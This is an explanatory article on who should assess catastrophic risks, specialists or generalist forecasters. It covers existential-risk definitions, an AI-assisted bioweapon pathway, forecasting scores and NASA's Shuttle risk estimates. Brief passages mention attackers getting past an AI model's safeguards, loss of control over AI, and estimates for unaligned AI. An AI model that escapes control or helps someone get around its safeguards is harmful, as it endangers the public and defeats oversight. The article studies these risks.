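# Domain specialists and generalist analysts in catastrophic risk assessment

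## How catastrophic risks are classified and assessed

Catastrophic risk assessment estimates how likely extremely harmful events are and how they would happen. Its usual subjects are pandemics, nuclear war, cyberattacks on power and water systems, loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence, and, at the extreme, human extinction. Most of these have never happened at the scale that worries people, so assessors can't calculate their frequency from past records the way insurers do for house fires. Assessments therefore rely on the judgement of people with different kinds of training, who often give very different answers.

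AI companies already have to act on some estimate of the chance that somebody will start an epidemic with an AI model's help within the next few years. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A virologist could estimate the chance of such an epidemic, as could a scholar of terrorism, an engineer who tests language models for dangerous knowledge, or a person with no background in any of these fields but a long record of good probability estimates about elections, wars and prices.

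A specialist, such as a virologist, has training or working experience in the field a question belongs to. Many studies use the term "domain expert" instead. A generalist assesses risks in many fields without specialist training in the one at issue. Professional risk analysts and forecasters are the usual examples. Superforecasters are generalists who have ranked among the most accurate participants in short-range forecasting tournaments.

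Whether someone is a specialist or a generalist depends on the question. A virologist is a generalist on malware and on terrorists' motives. Published surveys tend to obscure this. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), whose main source of numbers is a 2022 forecasting contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, notes that only 14 of the contest's domain experts were biosecurity specialists. The 272 experts surveyed for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* included corporate risk managers, professors, policymakers and staff of government safety institutes. Together they judged 24 risks, from loss of privacy to weapons, and few of them can have specialized in more than a handful. The survey in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) recruited more carefully, drawing its 76 experts from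 AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination and bias.

### Which outcomes count as existential

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the size of a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it affects each of them) and its probability. He left probability aside and sorted risks into six types by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A terminal harm kills its targets or cripples them permanently. A genocide is local and terminal, while a worldwide recession is global and endurable. Bostrom also classed a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as global and endurable, because humanity could recover from it. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life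 or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan could be terminal for the cities it hit but would not be an existential risk, whereas an all-out war between the United States and Russia might be.

Bostrom then divided existential risks by outcome. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a "crunch", people live on but never develop much further. In a "shriek", a technologically enhanced civilisation arises but achieves only a very small part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", such a civilisation slowly loses the things people value.

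Bostrom's account of probability matters more than his categories for deciding who should judge a risk. He used "probability" to mean the best current subjective estimate. Before the first atomic test there was some concern that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. That was physically impossible, but Bostrom counts it as a real existential risk at the time because people could not yet exclude it, and only physics could bring the estimate down to zero. If a risk in this sense is the best judgement anyone can make on present knowledge, choosing who judges it is a large part of measuring it.

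Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, revised the risk grid to use scope and severity as its axes. Scope now extends beyond "global" to harms that affect several generations and, further still, all future generations, which he calls pan-generational. Severity ranges from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. An existential risk is both pan-generational and crushing. This is clearer than the older version, since a disaster can affect everyone alive and still leave the future open. He also replaced the earlier labels "bangs" and "whimpers" with plainer classes: extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation of humanity's potential, and ruin after a good start.

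In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or a dystopia with no way out. He also sorts risks by source into natural, human-made and future ones, and a risk's category affects how he assesses it. Humans have lived with asteroids and volcanoes for a very long time, so Ord argues that the chance of extinction from natural causes in any one century must be tiny. He does not apply that argument directly to naturally arising pandemics. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a commentary on the book, notes that he classes them as future risks because air travel has changed how diseases spread and medicine has changed what people can do about them.

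*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom set the threshold for existential risk needlessly high, so that suffering on a planetary scale falls into a lesser category as long as humanity survives it. Greaves, who does use the concept, compares four definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, based on extinction, loss of actual value, loss of expected value and loss of potential. She suggests, without claiming a watertight argument, that the expected value and potential definitions amount to the same thing when "potential" is properly understood.

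Forecasters need precise definitions because a forecast question needs a test that everyone can apply on the day it resolves. People who tried to turn Ord's definition into a question found no workable test for dystopia, so they used only extinction and collapse. They had to define collapse in specific terms, for instance as fewer than a million people alive for at least a million years, and no discipline trains people to estimate the likelihood of such an outcome.

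"Catastrophic risk" means the chance of an event that causes very great harm, but the threshold for "very great" varies between studies.

### How a catastrophe unfolds

Definitions of catastrophic risk settle which outcomes count, but they don't much help an official decide whom to call. Schemes that classify risks by the stages of a disaster are more useful for that.

Avin, Wintle and colleagues, in *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), describe a scenario by the critical system it breaks, the mechanism that spreads the damage worldwide, and the failure to prevent or mitigate it. A critical system is any system or process whose disturbance beyond some limit could seriously reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. In an asteroid strike, the broken system is the food supply, the spreading mechanism is a cloud of dust, and the failure is the lack of any means to deflect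 the asteroid. Their critical systems range from physical conditions, through cells and organs, to food, health care and utilities. They hoped the scheme would serve as an index of the disciplines to have "at the table" for each scenario. But they warn that disciplines and critical systems don't match one to one, so a single system often needs several kinds of expert.

Assessing the failures also requires social science. A pandemic may begin because a government spent too little on watching for disease in animals, or because a laboratory let a virus escape. Even if the virus were much the same in both cases, the escape would raise questions about individual skill, an institution's incentives and staffing, and outside monitoring, on which a virologist has no special authority. Avin and colleagues point to the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, where the authorities that supervised Japan's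 nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it, a problem that no one would have found through reactor physics alone.

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) considers only extinction risks and divides the process leading to extinction into origin, scaling and endgame. Prevention is the layer of defence at the origin stage, response at the scaling stage, and resilience at the endgame.

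A risk's origin depends on how many people it takes to start the disaster and on what they know and want. Natural risks start without human action. A small group may cause harm that it did not foresee (an unseen risk), foresaw but did not intend (an accident), or wanted (a malicious risk). Large populations produce latent risks, such as burning fossil fuels before anyone understood the consequences; commons risks, where people know about the damage and carry on; and conflict.

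A catastrophe can reach a large scale in three ways. An asteroid strike is large from the outset. A nuclear war grows by leverage, in one or two very large jumps, because a few people are at the top of a long chain of command. An epidemic cascades through many moderate steps, which leaves more chances to intervene.

In the endgame, a catastrophe can kill everyone directly by being everywhere (ubiquity), by travelling with people (vector), or through someone hunting them down (agency). It can also cause extinction indirectly, by ruining people's habitat or removing a capability they need to survive in the long run.

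Under this scheme, a terrorist group's release of an engineered virus is a malicious, cascading, vector risk. Two nuclear wars can be classified differently. One that starts with a false alarm and ends in nuclear winter is an accident, leverage, habitat risk, while one that grows out of a conventional war and leaves a civilisation that never recovers is a conflict, leverage, capability risk. An engineer who understands early-warning radar can contribute a good deal to assessing the false alarm but not much to assessing the conventional war.

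Regulators have gone another way and sort mainly by hazard. The European Union has a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply with its AI Act. The European Commission divides it into chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) sets out, signatories always treat four risks as systemic:

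- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, usually shortened to CBRN
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Companies that sign the Code also follow a structured process to find risks beyond the four it names, and accept rules on who may assess them. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), this search must cover risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society at large. The four named risks differ in kind. For example, CBRN is a family of weapons and materials, cyber offence is a skill, and loss of control is a situation that people and machines could end up in. A company can find a recognised weapons specialist fairly easily. Researchers also study loss of control, but they have no past cases on the scale the Code covers.

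### The epidemic, stage by stage

Go back to the epidemic that someone starts with an AI model's help, and follow it from beginning to end.

Assessing the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack begins with estimating how many people want to carry one out, how many of them could get hold of a capable model, and how many could get past its safeguards. Scholars of terrorism, intelligence analysts and people who test AI systems know something about these questions, which training in microbiology doesn't cover.

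Much of the skill at the laboratory stage is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Working virologists know from their own failures how much more than a written protocol it takes to get a result. The AI part of the question depends on uplift, which is how much better a person does the task with the model than without it. A virologist can identify where novices get stuck, but judging whether a given model would help them past those points also requires knowledge of the model.

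If the attempt succeeds, the outcome depends on how the pathogen spreads, which epidemiologists have the tools to assess. A long incubation period, for example, lets a pathogen travel widely before anybody notices it. Avin and colleagues add that a modern pandemic can move through airports and other transit hubs. The outcome also depends heavily on whether governments act early and cooperate, which is a matter of politics and public administration.

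The last stage is social collapse or worse. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that a disease would have to reach people in disaster shelters, submarine crews and isolated peoples to kill everyone directly. They call it an open question whether a much smaller surviving population would rebuild. Historians and archaeologists have studied smaller collapses, but no profession specializes in collapse on this scale.

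Nobody has all of this knowledge. The virologist is a specialist on the laboratory and a generalist on nearly everything before and after it. When she gives one number for the whole sequence, she is doing much the same work as the forecaster, with better information about one step.

Other risks have the same structure, and understanding how a disaster starts usually requires different fields from understanding how it develops.

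| Risk | Fields that bear on how it starts | Fields that bear on how far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | Virology, animal health | Epidemiology, public health, transport |
| Engineered pandemic | Terrorism studies, virology, laboratory safety, AI testing | Epidemiology, public health, politics |
| Nuclear war | Military command, warning systems, diplomacy | Climate science, agriculture |
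| Attack on power or water systems | Computer security, criminology, intelligence | Electrical engineering, emergency planning |
| Loss of control of an AI system | Machine learning, computer security | Economics, politics, infrastructure |
| Asteroid impact | Astronomy | Climate science, agriculture |

Climate science and agriculture appear twice in the last column. Avin and colleagues point out that this overlap has a practical use, since asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars could all dim the sun and starve people, and a way to produce food without sunlight would help against any of them. Astronomers and missile officers rarely have reason to talk to each other, so a generalist is better placed to notice the connection, though she will need climate scientists to tell her whether it is real.

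### Five tasks

Assessing a risk covers at least five jobs: finding hazards, tracing the pathways from hazard to harm, estimating each step, estimating the whole, and comparing one risk with another. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a similar sequence for the Code's signatories, who identify risks, analyse and evaluate their likelihood and severity, decide whether the level is acceptable, and reduce it if it isn't. The dispute between specialists and generalists changes from job to job, so people who argue about who should assess risks without naming the job are often arguing about different things.

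Finding hazards can depend entirely on specialists. Bostrom gives the example of Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and instead produced a modified mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half the vaccinated ones. A risk analyst would probably not have thought of this hazard. But specialists tend to look for hazards within their own fields, and some hazards don't belong to any field yet. Bostrom included a category called "something unforeseen", for which it is hard to identify a specialist. Ord gave unforeseen human-made risks about a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, some thirty times his figure for nuclear war.

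Tracing pathways means building a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a hazard leads to harm, with a probability or quantity for each step. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the practice to the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* of American nuclear power plants. Its engineers used fault trees, which start from an unwanted event such as core damage and work backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. They also used event trees, which start from a first mishap and branch forward as each safety system works or fails. These methods suit a reactor because engineers can list most of the ways it could fail in advance. Jackson and colleagues think the methods suit general-purpose AI much less well without adaptation, because nobody can make such a list. Few people would leave specialists out of building a risk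 model, but there is more room for argument over who should check the trees for missing branches.

The dispute sharpens when someone has to assign a probability to each step. A specialist knows what a step involves but may not be good at judging whether its probability is 4% or 20%. This skill is called calibration. A calibrated judge's 20% forecasts come true about 20% of the time. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from domain experts among the obstacles to using Bayesian networks. These networks, one of the leading methods, are diagrams that show which steps depend on which others and how strongly.

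To estimate the whole, an assessor can multiply the steps. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability of extinction from a given risk as

p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe at all, g the probability that the catastrophe becomes global given that it has happened, and e the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Suppose, purely for illustration, that c is 10%, g is 5% and e is 0.1%. Then p is 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000. To halve any one factor halves the result, which is why they advise comparing how often one could halve each of them. The same arithmetic magnifies mistakes. If all three figures are three times too low, the answer is 27 times too low, about 1 in 7,400 in truth. The "given that" matters too. An epidemiologist who estimates g by thinking of ordinary outbreaks will go wrong if the pathogens that reach this stage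 are ones that somebody designed to spread.

The alternative to multiplying a chain of estimated probabilities is to start with how often comparable events have happened and adjust. Generalist forecasters often work this way. A long chain of guesses and a loose historical comparison can both mislead, and when their results differ by a factor of a hundred, no neutral test can settle which is closer.

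Comparing catastrophic risks usually falls to generalists, because nobody specialises in all of them. The best-known comparison is Toby Ord's table, which puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from "unaligned artificial intelligence", about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and about 1 in 10,000 from naturally arising pandemics. Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* found even that range surprisingly narrow. It also objected that Ord never says whether the AI figure covers only systems that seize power for themselves, or also systems that make catastrophic mistakes, serve a malicious owner or destabilise nuclear deterrence, which makes the ranking hard to check. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024)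 judged that climate risk was falling and that nuclear risk had risen with the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Such an update draws on the work of climate scientists and specialists in war, but the resulting ranking is still one person's judgement.

### Base rates, elicitation, medians and scores

A base rate is how often events of a kind have happened in the past, used as a starting estimate. If a river has flooded a town three times in a hundred years, the base rate is 3% a year, or about a 26% chance of at least one flood in ten years. Choosing which kind of event to count is harder than doing the arithmetic. For an epidemic that someone starts with an AI model's help, one could count natural epidemics, deliberate releases, laboratory escapes, or past cases in which a new technology put a weapon in more hands, and each would give a different starting estimate. For human extinction, the count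 is necessarily zero because no one would be left to record it.

Elicitation is a structured way to get numerical judgements from people. In a simple version, each person gives a low, a best and a high estimate, such as 1%, 3% and 10%. A Delphi study does this in rounds, and participants see the group's answers and reasons between rounds. Someone whose best estimate was 3% may raise it to 5% after learning that the group's median was 6% and seeing arguments she had not considered. The MIT panel used this method.

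The median is the middle answer, with as many answers above it as below. If five people say 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 40%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.3%. One very high estimate can raise the mean a lot while barely changing the median. Estimates of rare disasters are usually spread out like this, which matters when comparing the MIT panel's headline probabilities, which are means, with the tournament's published forecasts, which are medians.

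The Brier score measures the accuracy of a forecast once the outcome is known. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

Two Cold War forecasts that Bostrom repeats show the uses and limits of scoring forecasts. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union "somewhere between one out of three and even". John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to shape early American nuclear strategy, was reportedly certain that it would come. If both forecasts are judged at the end of the Soviet Union using the Brier score, which runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), Kennedy gets between 0.11 and 0.25 and von Neumann gets 1. Both men had far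 better information than the public. But von Neumann gave no date, so strictly his forecast can't be scored. One outcome also tells us little about Kennedy's skill, because a good forecaster gives a 1 in 3 chance to many events that don't happen.

Scores are less informative when the probabilities are small. Suppose one group gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it does not occur. Their squared-error scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001. The estimates differ tenfold, but the scores differ by only about 0.0001, so it would take hundreds of such questions to show which group was closer to the truth. Forecasts of human extinction cannot be scored at all. Bostrom remarks that betting on extinction would be foolish because a winner could not collect.

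### Thresholds

Studies also differ in what they count as catastrophic. Forecasters have estimated the probability of events that kill 10% of humanity within five years, 10 million people, or 100,000 people. The largest of these thresholds is more than 800 million deaths, about 8,000 times the smallest. By official counts, COVID-19 killed about seven million people, and the true toll is probably two or three times that. It passed the 100,000 threshold in its first months and very likely passed the 10 million threshold, but it killed far less than 1% of the world's population.

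The estimate also depends on the length of the forecast window. In the tournament's final round, the superforecasters' median probability that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of the population was 0.25% by 2030 and 4% by 2100, a sixteenfold difference.

Some assessments also count harms other than deaths as catastrophic. The MIT panel gave 18 of its 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, assuming governments and companies add no new safeguards. More than a million deaths would count, but so would the collapse of democratic norms or more than $100 billion in damage, a threshold Hurricane Katrina passed in 2005.

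## The case that specialists are needed

Anyone who estimates the probability of a catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it must estimate each one, and advocates of specialists think outsiders have no good grounds for doing so. Their case consists of four claims. Specialists know which step of a pathway usually fails. Much of what they know is tacit, so outsiders can't learn it by reading. Some of the rest is classified, or withheld because it is dangerous. And specialists in crime, terrorism and intelligence understand how attackers behave and choose their methods. The claims are independent, and some specialists accept one and reject another.

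### The step that usually fails

Suppose an attack succeeds only if all five of its steps succeed, and an assessor who knows nothing about any of them gives each a 50% chance. The assessor's estimate for the whole attack is then 0.5⁵, or about 3.1%. A specialist accepts four of these guesses but knows that the remaining step succeeds only 2% of the time. Her estimate is 0.5⁴ × 0.02 = 0.125%, which is 25 times lower.

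Corrections like this mostly lower the estimate. If the specialist had found that the step always succeeds, the answer would only have doubled, to 6.25%. A 50% guess can be too high by any factor, but too low by at most a factor of two. So an outsider who assumes even odds for whatever she doesn't understand will tend to overstate the risk of any long chain with a very hard step in it.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley, a George Mason University researcher who studies weapons programmes, argues that public assessments of biological weapons go wrong because analysts treat progress in designing an agent as progress towards a weapon. Design is only the first stage, and each later stage needs different skills and gives the material another chance to spoil. Even with state backing, the American and Soviet programmes both at times hit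 contamination problems they could not overcome and lost agents partway through. She adds that the stages have to fit together, which takes organisation and management as well as science. An outsider may leave this coordination out of the list of steps altogether, as well as overestimate the chance of success at the steps listed.

Franz and Alexanian asked 14 anonymous biosecurity experts about common misconceptions. One estimated that finding out what the steps are might take ten hours with a search engine and one hour with ChatGPT, but that everything else would then take months and years. Saving nine hours at the start of such a long process changes very little. On this view, the useful question about any new technology is whether it speeds up the stage that was holding people back.

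### Skill that nobody can write down

The claim about tacit knowledge is partly an answer to the objection that an outsider might ask the specialist for a list of hard steps and do the arithmetic herself. If practitioners can't fully say what makes a step hard, they can't fully convey it in a briefing either.

Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* draws on interviews with biosecurity professionals who had spent decades in laboratories. They described biology as an apprenticeship, closer to plumbing or surgery than to other sciences, in which people learn by failing repeatedly beside an experienced practitioner. Even moving a small amount of liquid between containers can take a student fifty attempts. Instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, and the interviewees don't consider finding them the hard part.

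Ouagrham-Gormley thinks even this account is too narrow, because it places all the skill in individuals. Teams also hold knowledge that no single member has, which tends to be lost when the team breaks up, and organisations hold more in their working habits. Her main evidence comes from the Soviet Union, where one institute designed anthrax and smallpox weapons and sent them to other plants for production. The plants received extensive protocols and samples but could not make the weapons until the designers came in person. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, production of the anthrax weapon took five years. Visiting scientists filled the gaps in knowledge, but adapting the process to the local plant still took three years of experiment, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

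The usual example outside government is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with an estimated $1 billion and a staff that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. It sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop and harmed nobody. Olvera attributes the failure to a series of missteps. Each stage may have looked correct on paper, but the cult lacked the experience to notice its mistakes.

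If skill of this kind is the main barrier, an assessor learns little about the risk from a language model's score on a biology exam. Most tests of models in biology measure textbook knowledge, and a language model did not significantly help novices in a laboratory trial published in early 2026. Novices also have trouble telling when a model's advice is wrong. Ouagrham-Gormley considers this the deeper problem, because troubleshooting help is useful only to someone who can judge it.

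Specialists disagree about this. Another of Franz and Alexanian's experts denied that tacit knowledge is much of a barrier now, and doubted that it was one 20 or 30 years ago. This expert thought a determined small group could succeed with some weapons, and attributed the opposing view partly to a book based on interviews with former Soviet weapons scientists, who would naturally say that only people with their special skills could do the work. That is a fair worry about testimony, but it explains the five years at Stepnogorsk less well, because a delay is nothing to boast about. A reader with laboratory experience told Olvera that she had somewhat exaggerated how delicate the work is, and that Aum's incompetence was too unusual to generalise from. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation,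 that recent results are removing the barrier.

Even the most sceptical of Olvera's interviewees expected that general-purpose laboratory robots, guided by AI that has learned from thousands of experiments, could eventually make the skill transferable. The argument from tacit knowledge is therefore weaker for forecasts to 2100 than for forecasts to 2030.

### Information that outsiders never see

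Some relevant knowledge has been written down, but the public can't access it. The expert who doubted the tacit barrier also said that much of the published writing on biological weapons is wrong, and that correcting it is hard because so much of the subject is classified. AI companies face the same problem. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Anthropic's documentation for one of its models, in which the company blames restricted information for its "limited understanding of the threat actors" and of how their capabilities translate into real-world risk. Even extensive testing of a model may not show a company who would misuse it.

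Other knowledge is kept private by custom. People who work on biological risk often refuse to discuss particular dangers in public because they worry that a vivid description could give somebody the idea. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish describe how newcomers are told to avoid the topic unless they are already experts, and can't be told why, since the explanation might itself be hazardous. The custom has also shaped the forecasting data. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected its forecasts of catastrophe and extinction from engineered pathogens without asking for written reasons. On other questions, participants could read each other's arguments and change their minds, but on these, superforecasters had no way to learn what the biologists in the tournament knew.

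This claim is strong, but it covers fewer people than it seems to. A university virologist usually has no security clearance, and she knows no more about a hostile state's weapons programme than a forecaster does. The people who do know can't show their reasons, so everyone else has to take their estimates on trust. Appeals to hidden knowledge can also support either higher or lower estimates of risk. One of Franz and Alexanian's experts stressed that people don't learn how to turn a pathogen into a weapon from the open literature or in graduate school, and found this reassuring. The expert who mentioned classification thought the open literature made the risk look too low.

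### What attackers want

Practitioners say biological attacks are rare mainly because few people choose to attempt them. Olvera reports their reasoning in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*. Attackers weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a weapon, and they can't control when a virus spreads or whom it infects. A state that vaccinated its own people first would give its plan away. Bombs, guns, chemical weapons and cyberattacks are cheaper, quicker and more predictable. By her count, the only bioterrorist attack to kill anyone since the 1980s was the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States. That country alone now produces nearly 10,000 new doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, as Transformer points out, so a shortage of training can't be the whole explanation for why attacks are so rare.

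Olvera argues that an AI model that helps someone plan, buy supplies and coordinate helps with a bomb just as much as with a pathogen, which tests of biological knowledge would miss. If every method gets easier at once, an attacker has no new reason to switch to biology.

The argument that contagious diseases make poor weapons because they can't be aimed applies to ordinary attackers, who want something from the world and expect to go on living in it. It is weaker for the attackers who matter most for extinction, because someone who wants to kill everyone won't mind where a disease spreads. States haven't always followed this logic either, since the Soviet Union developed smallpox, which is contagious, as a weapon. Olvera herself expects that new kinds of attacker could appear, for instance if economic upheaval leaves more people disturbed and resentful.

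The most fully developed version of the argument comes from cybersecurity. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, begin with the textbook division of risk assessment into identifying a hazard and estimating its frequency and consequences. A benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks for a model, identifies a hazard and contributes part of the frequency estimate by measuring how reliably the model can do the job. It does not measure whether criminals will choose to use the model or how much harm they will do with it.

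Two researchers at Cisco expect attackers to adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them reach many more victims at once, needs little expertise, or gets past defences at least as well as their current tools. The amount of harm depends on who adopts it, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it enables people to attack who couldn't before.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. Several studies had found that language models write effective phishing emails, and the technique seems to meet most of the conditions for adoption. But the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. A count by an independent anti-phishing group rose until March 2023 and then fell suddenly, which the group attributed to the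 closure of Freenom, a service that gave away internet domain names. If closing a free domain service cut attacks that sharply, writing emails was probably never what limited phishers. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, the studies were wrong to measure how convincing the models' emails were.

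Lukošiūtė and Swanda then ran their own test, with 100 neutrally worded questions of the kind an attacker might ask an assistant during an attack. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro responded to at least 90% of them and got between a third and just over half right. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, although the models' capability alone looks worrying, because the help sped up familiar techniques for people who already had technical knowledge and opened up no new kind of attack.

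That rating is still a judgement, and because the framework attaches no probabilities to its factors, nobody could score the rating afterwards. The authors also raise the serious objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become threats, and that broad testing at least gives early warning. They reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities somehow. They also warned that their rating would rise if freely downloadable models became much more accurate, or if somebody automated the laborious later stages of a ransomware attack. Both the models and attackers' use of them have advanced a long way since then. The framework holds up better than the rating, since it already included adoption as something to watch.

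### Thorstad against Ord

In *Exaggerating the risks*, a series on his blog *Reflective Altruism*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that writers on existential risk, including Ord, rate biological risk far higher than most specialists do. Ord's estimate, one of the best known in the field, gives engineered pandemics about a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Thorstad thinks that experts generally consider the risk very low, and that everyone else would do well to follow them.

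Thorstad's evidence of expert opinion begins with Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris of King's College London. They disputed several common beliefs, including that synthetic biology is making it easier for non-experts to manipulate dangerous pathogens, as Gizmodo reported in *Are The Threats From Synthetic Bioweapons Being Exaggerated?* A King's College release, *Heightened biosecurity threat is often exaggerated* (2014), compares biology with aeronautics, where de-skilling has not made specialised expertise irrelevant. He also relies on an expert panel about bioweapons that one of the King's researchers convened, and on a paper by David Sarpong and colleagues, who found little support for alarming headlines about amateur science.

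Readers of Thorstad's series replied that his evidence is a thin basis for a claim about most specialists. By one count, it consists of two papers by a total of seven authors and a panel of four. They also pointed to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where the domain experts' median probability of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 rose from 0.7% to 1%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.1% to 0.01%. According to his critics, Thorstad cited the superforecasters' fall but not the experts' rise, even though he argues that people should defer to experts. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is only about three times the experts' figure, and it also covers outcomes short of extinction.

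The tournament is poor evidence too, though, because people who already worried about existential risk were more likely to take part. About 42% of its experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where that worry is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Few of the experts specialised in biosecurity, which also weakens the evidence.

The disagreement is also partly about dates. The King's researchers were writing about the biology of 2014, while Ord's estimate covers a century. Specialists can be right that amateurs pose little danger today without knowing much about the danger they will pose later this century. Thorstad accepts that technology will advance but wants a further argument for a figure as high as Ord's. Neither side has a representative survey of specialists' views, so his claim about their opinion remains unproven, but his request for an argument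 doesn't depend on that claim. Practitioners have named the steps at which well-funded programmes failed, and a writer who puts the risk at 1 in 30 ought to explain how an attacker would get past them.

### Engineers and managers at NASA

The Space Shuttle flew often enough to test estimates of its risk. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986, found estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew that ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that the higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

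The Shuttle made 135 flights and lost two vehicles, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*, a rate of about 1 loss in 68 flights. If the true risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

The engineers seem to have had the kind of advantage that advocates of specialists describe. Rubber seals in the booster rockets had eroded on earlier flights. The damage was only a third as deep as a cut that had made a seal fail in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had never meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that nobody understood the joint. Someone who knew what the seals were for would have seen a warning in flights that the managers counted as successes.

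However, the case is a poor test of specialists against generalists. The managers ran the programme they were rating, so they were not independent risk analysts, and some of them were engineers. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, defended the 1 in 100,000 figure to Congress as a "design objective" based on engineering judgement, not calculation.

Independent risk analysts had assessed the danger of a booster failure before the accident, and they did rather well. Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed* describes a federal panel that reviewed the hazards of launching radioactive payloads. Using three professional risk analysts' work on the failure rates of 1,903 earlier solid-rocket launches, the panel put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 1,000, a hundred times NASA's figure. It raised the difference with NASA before the accident. Silveira objected that the calculation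 ignored advances in rocket design, and recalled that similar estimates for the Apollo missions had been "so pessimistic that we threw away the study". Feynman also relied on a count of past launches, an approach that required no knowledge of the seals. A range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman allowed for improvements in mature designs and for special care, and thought a rate slightly better than 1 in 100 might be possible for each of the Shuttle's two boosters.

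The engineers also disagreed with each other about the chance of a main engine failure. Those at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated it at 1 in 10,000, those at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300, and an independent engineer who advised NASA at 1 or 2 in 100. Rocketdyne's engineers, who gave the most optimistic figure, may have known the engine's strengths best, but they also had a product to defend.

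Later work suggests that the engineers underestimated the risk too. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report a retrospective analysis that used everything NASA had learned by the end of the programme and put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12. According to *Shuttle Risk Progression*, which summarises this kind of analysis, the risk did not improve appreciably over the first 25 flights, the last of which ended in the loss of *Challenger*. On those figures, the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was about eight times too low. Of the early risk analyses that Benjamin and colleagues plot, one came fairly close, at 1 in 35, and another was far off, at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. They also estimate that a detailed step-by-step analysis just before the *Challenger* flight would have put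 the risk about five times too low, because it would have missed or underrated the failures that later destroyed *Challenger* and *Columbia*.

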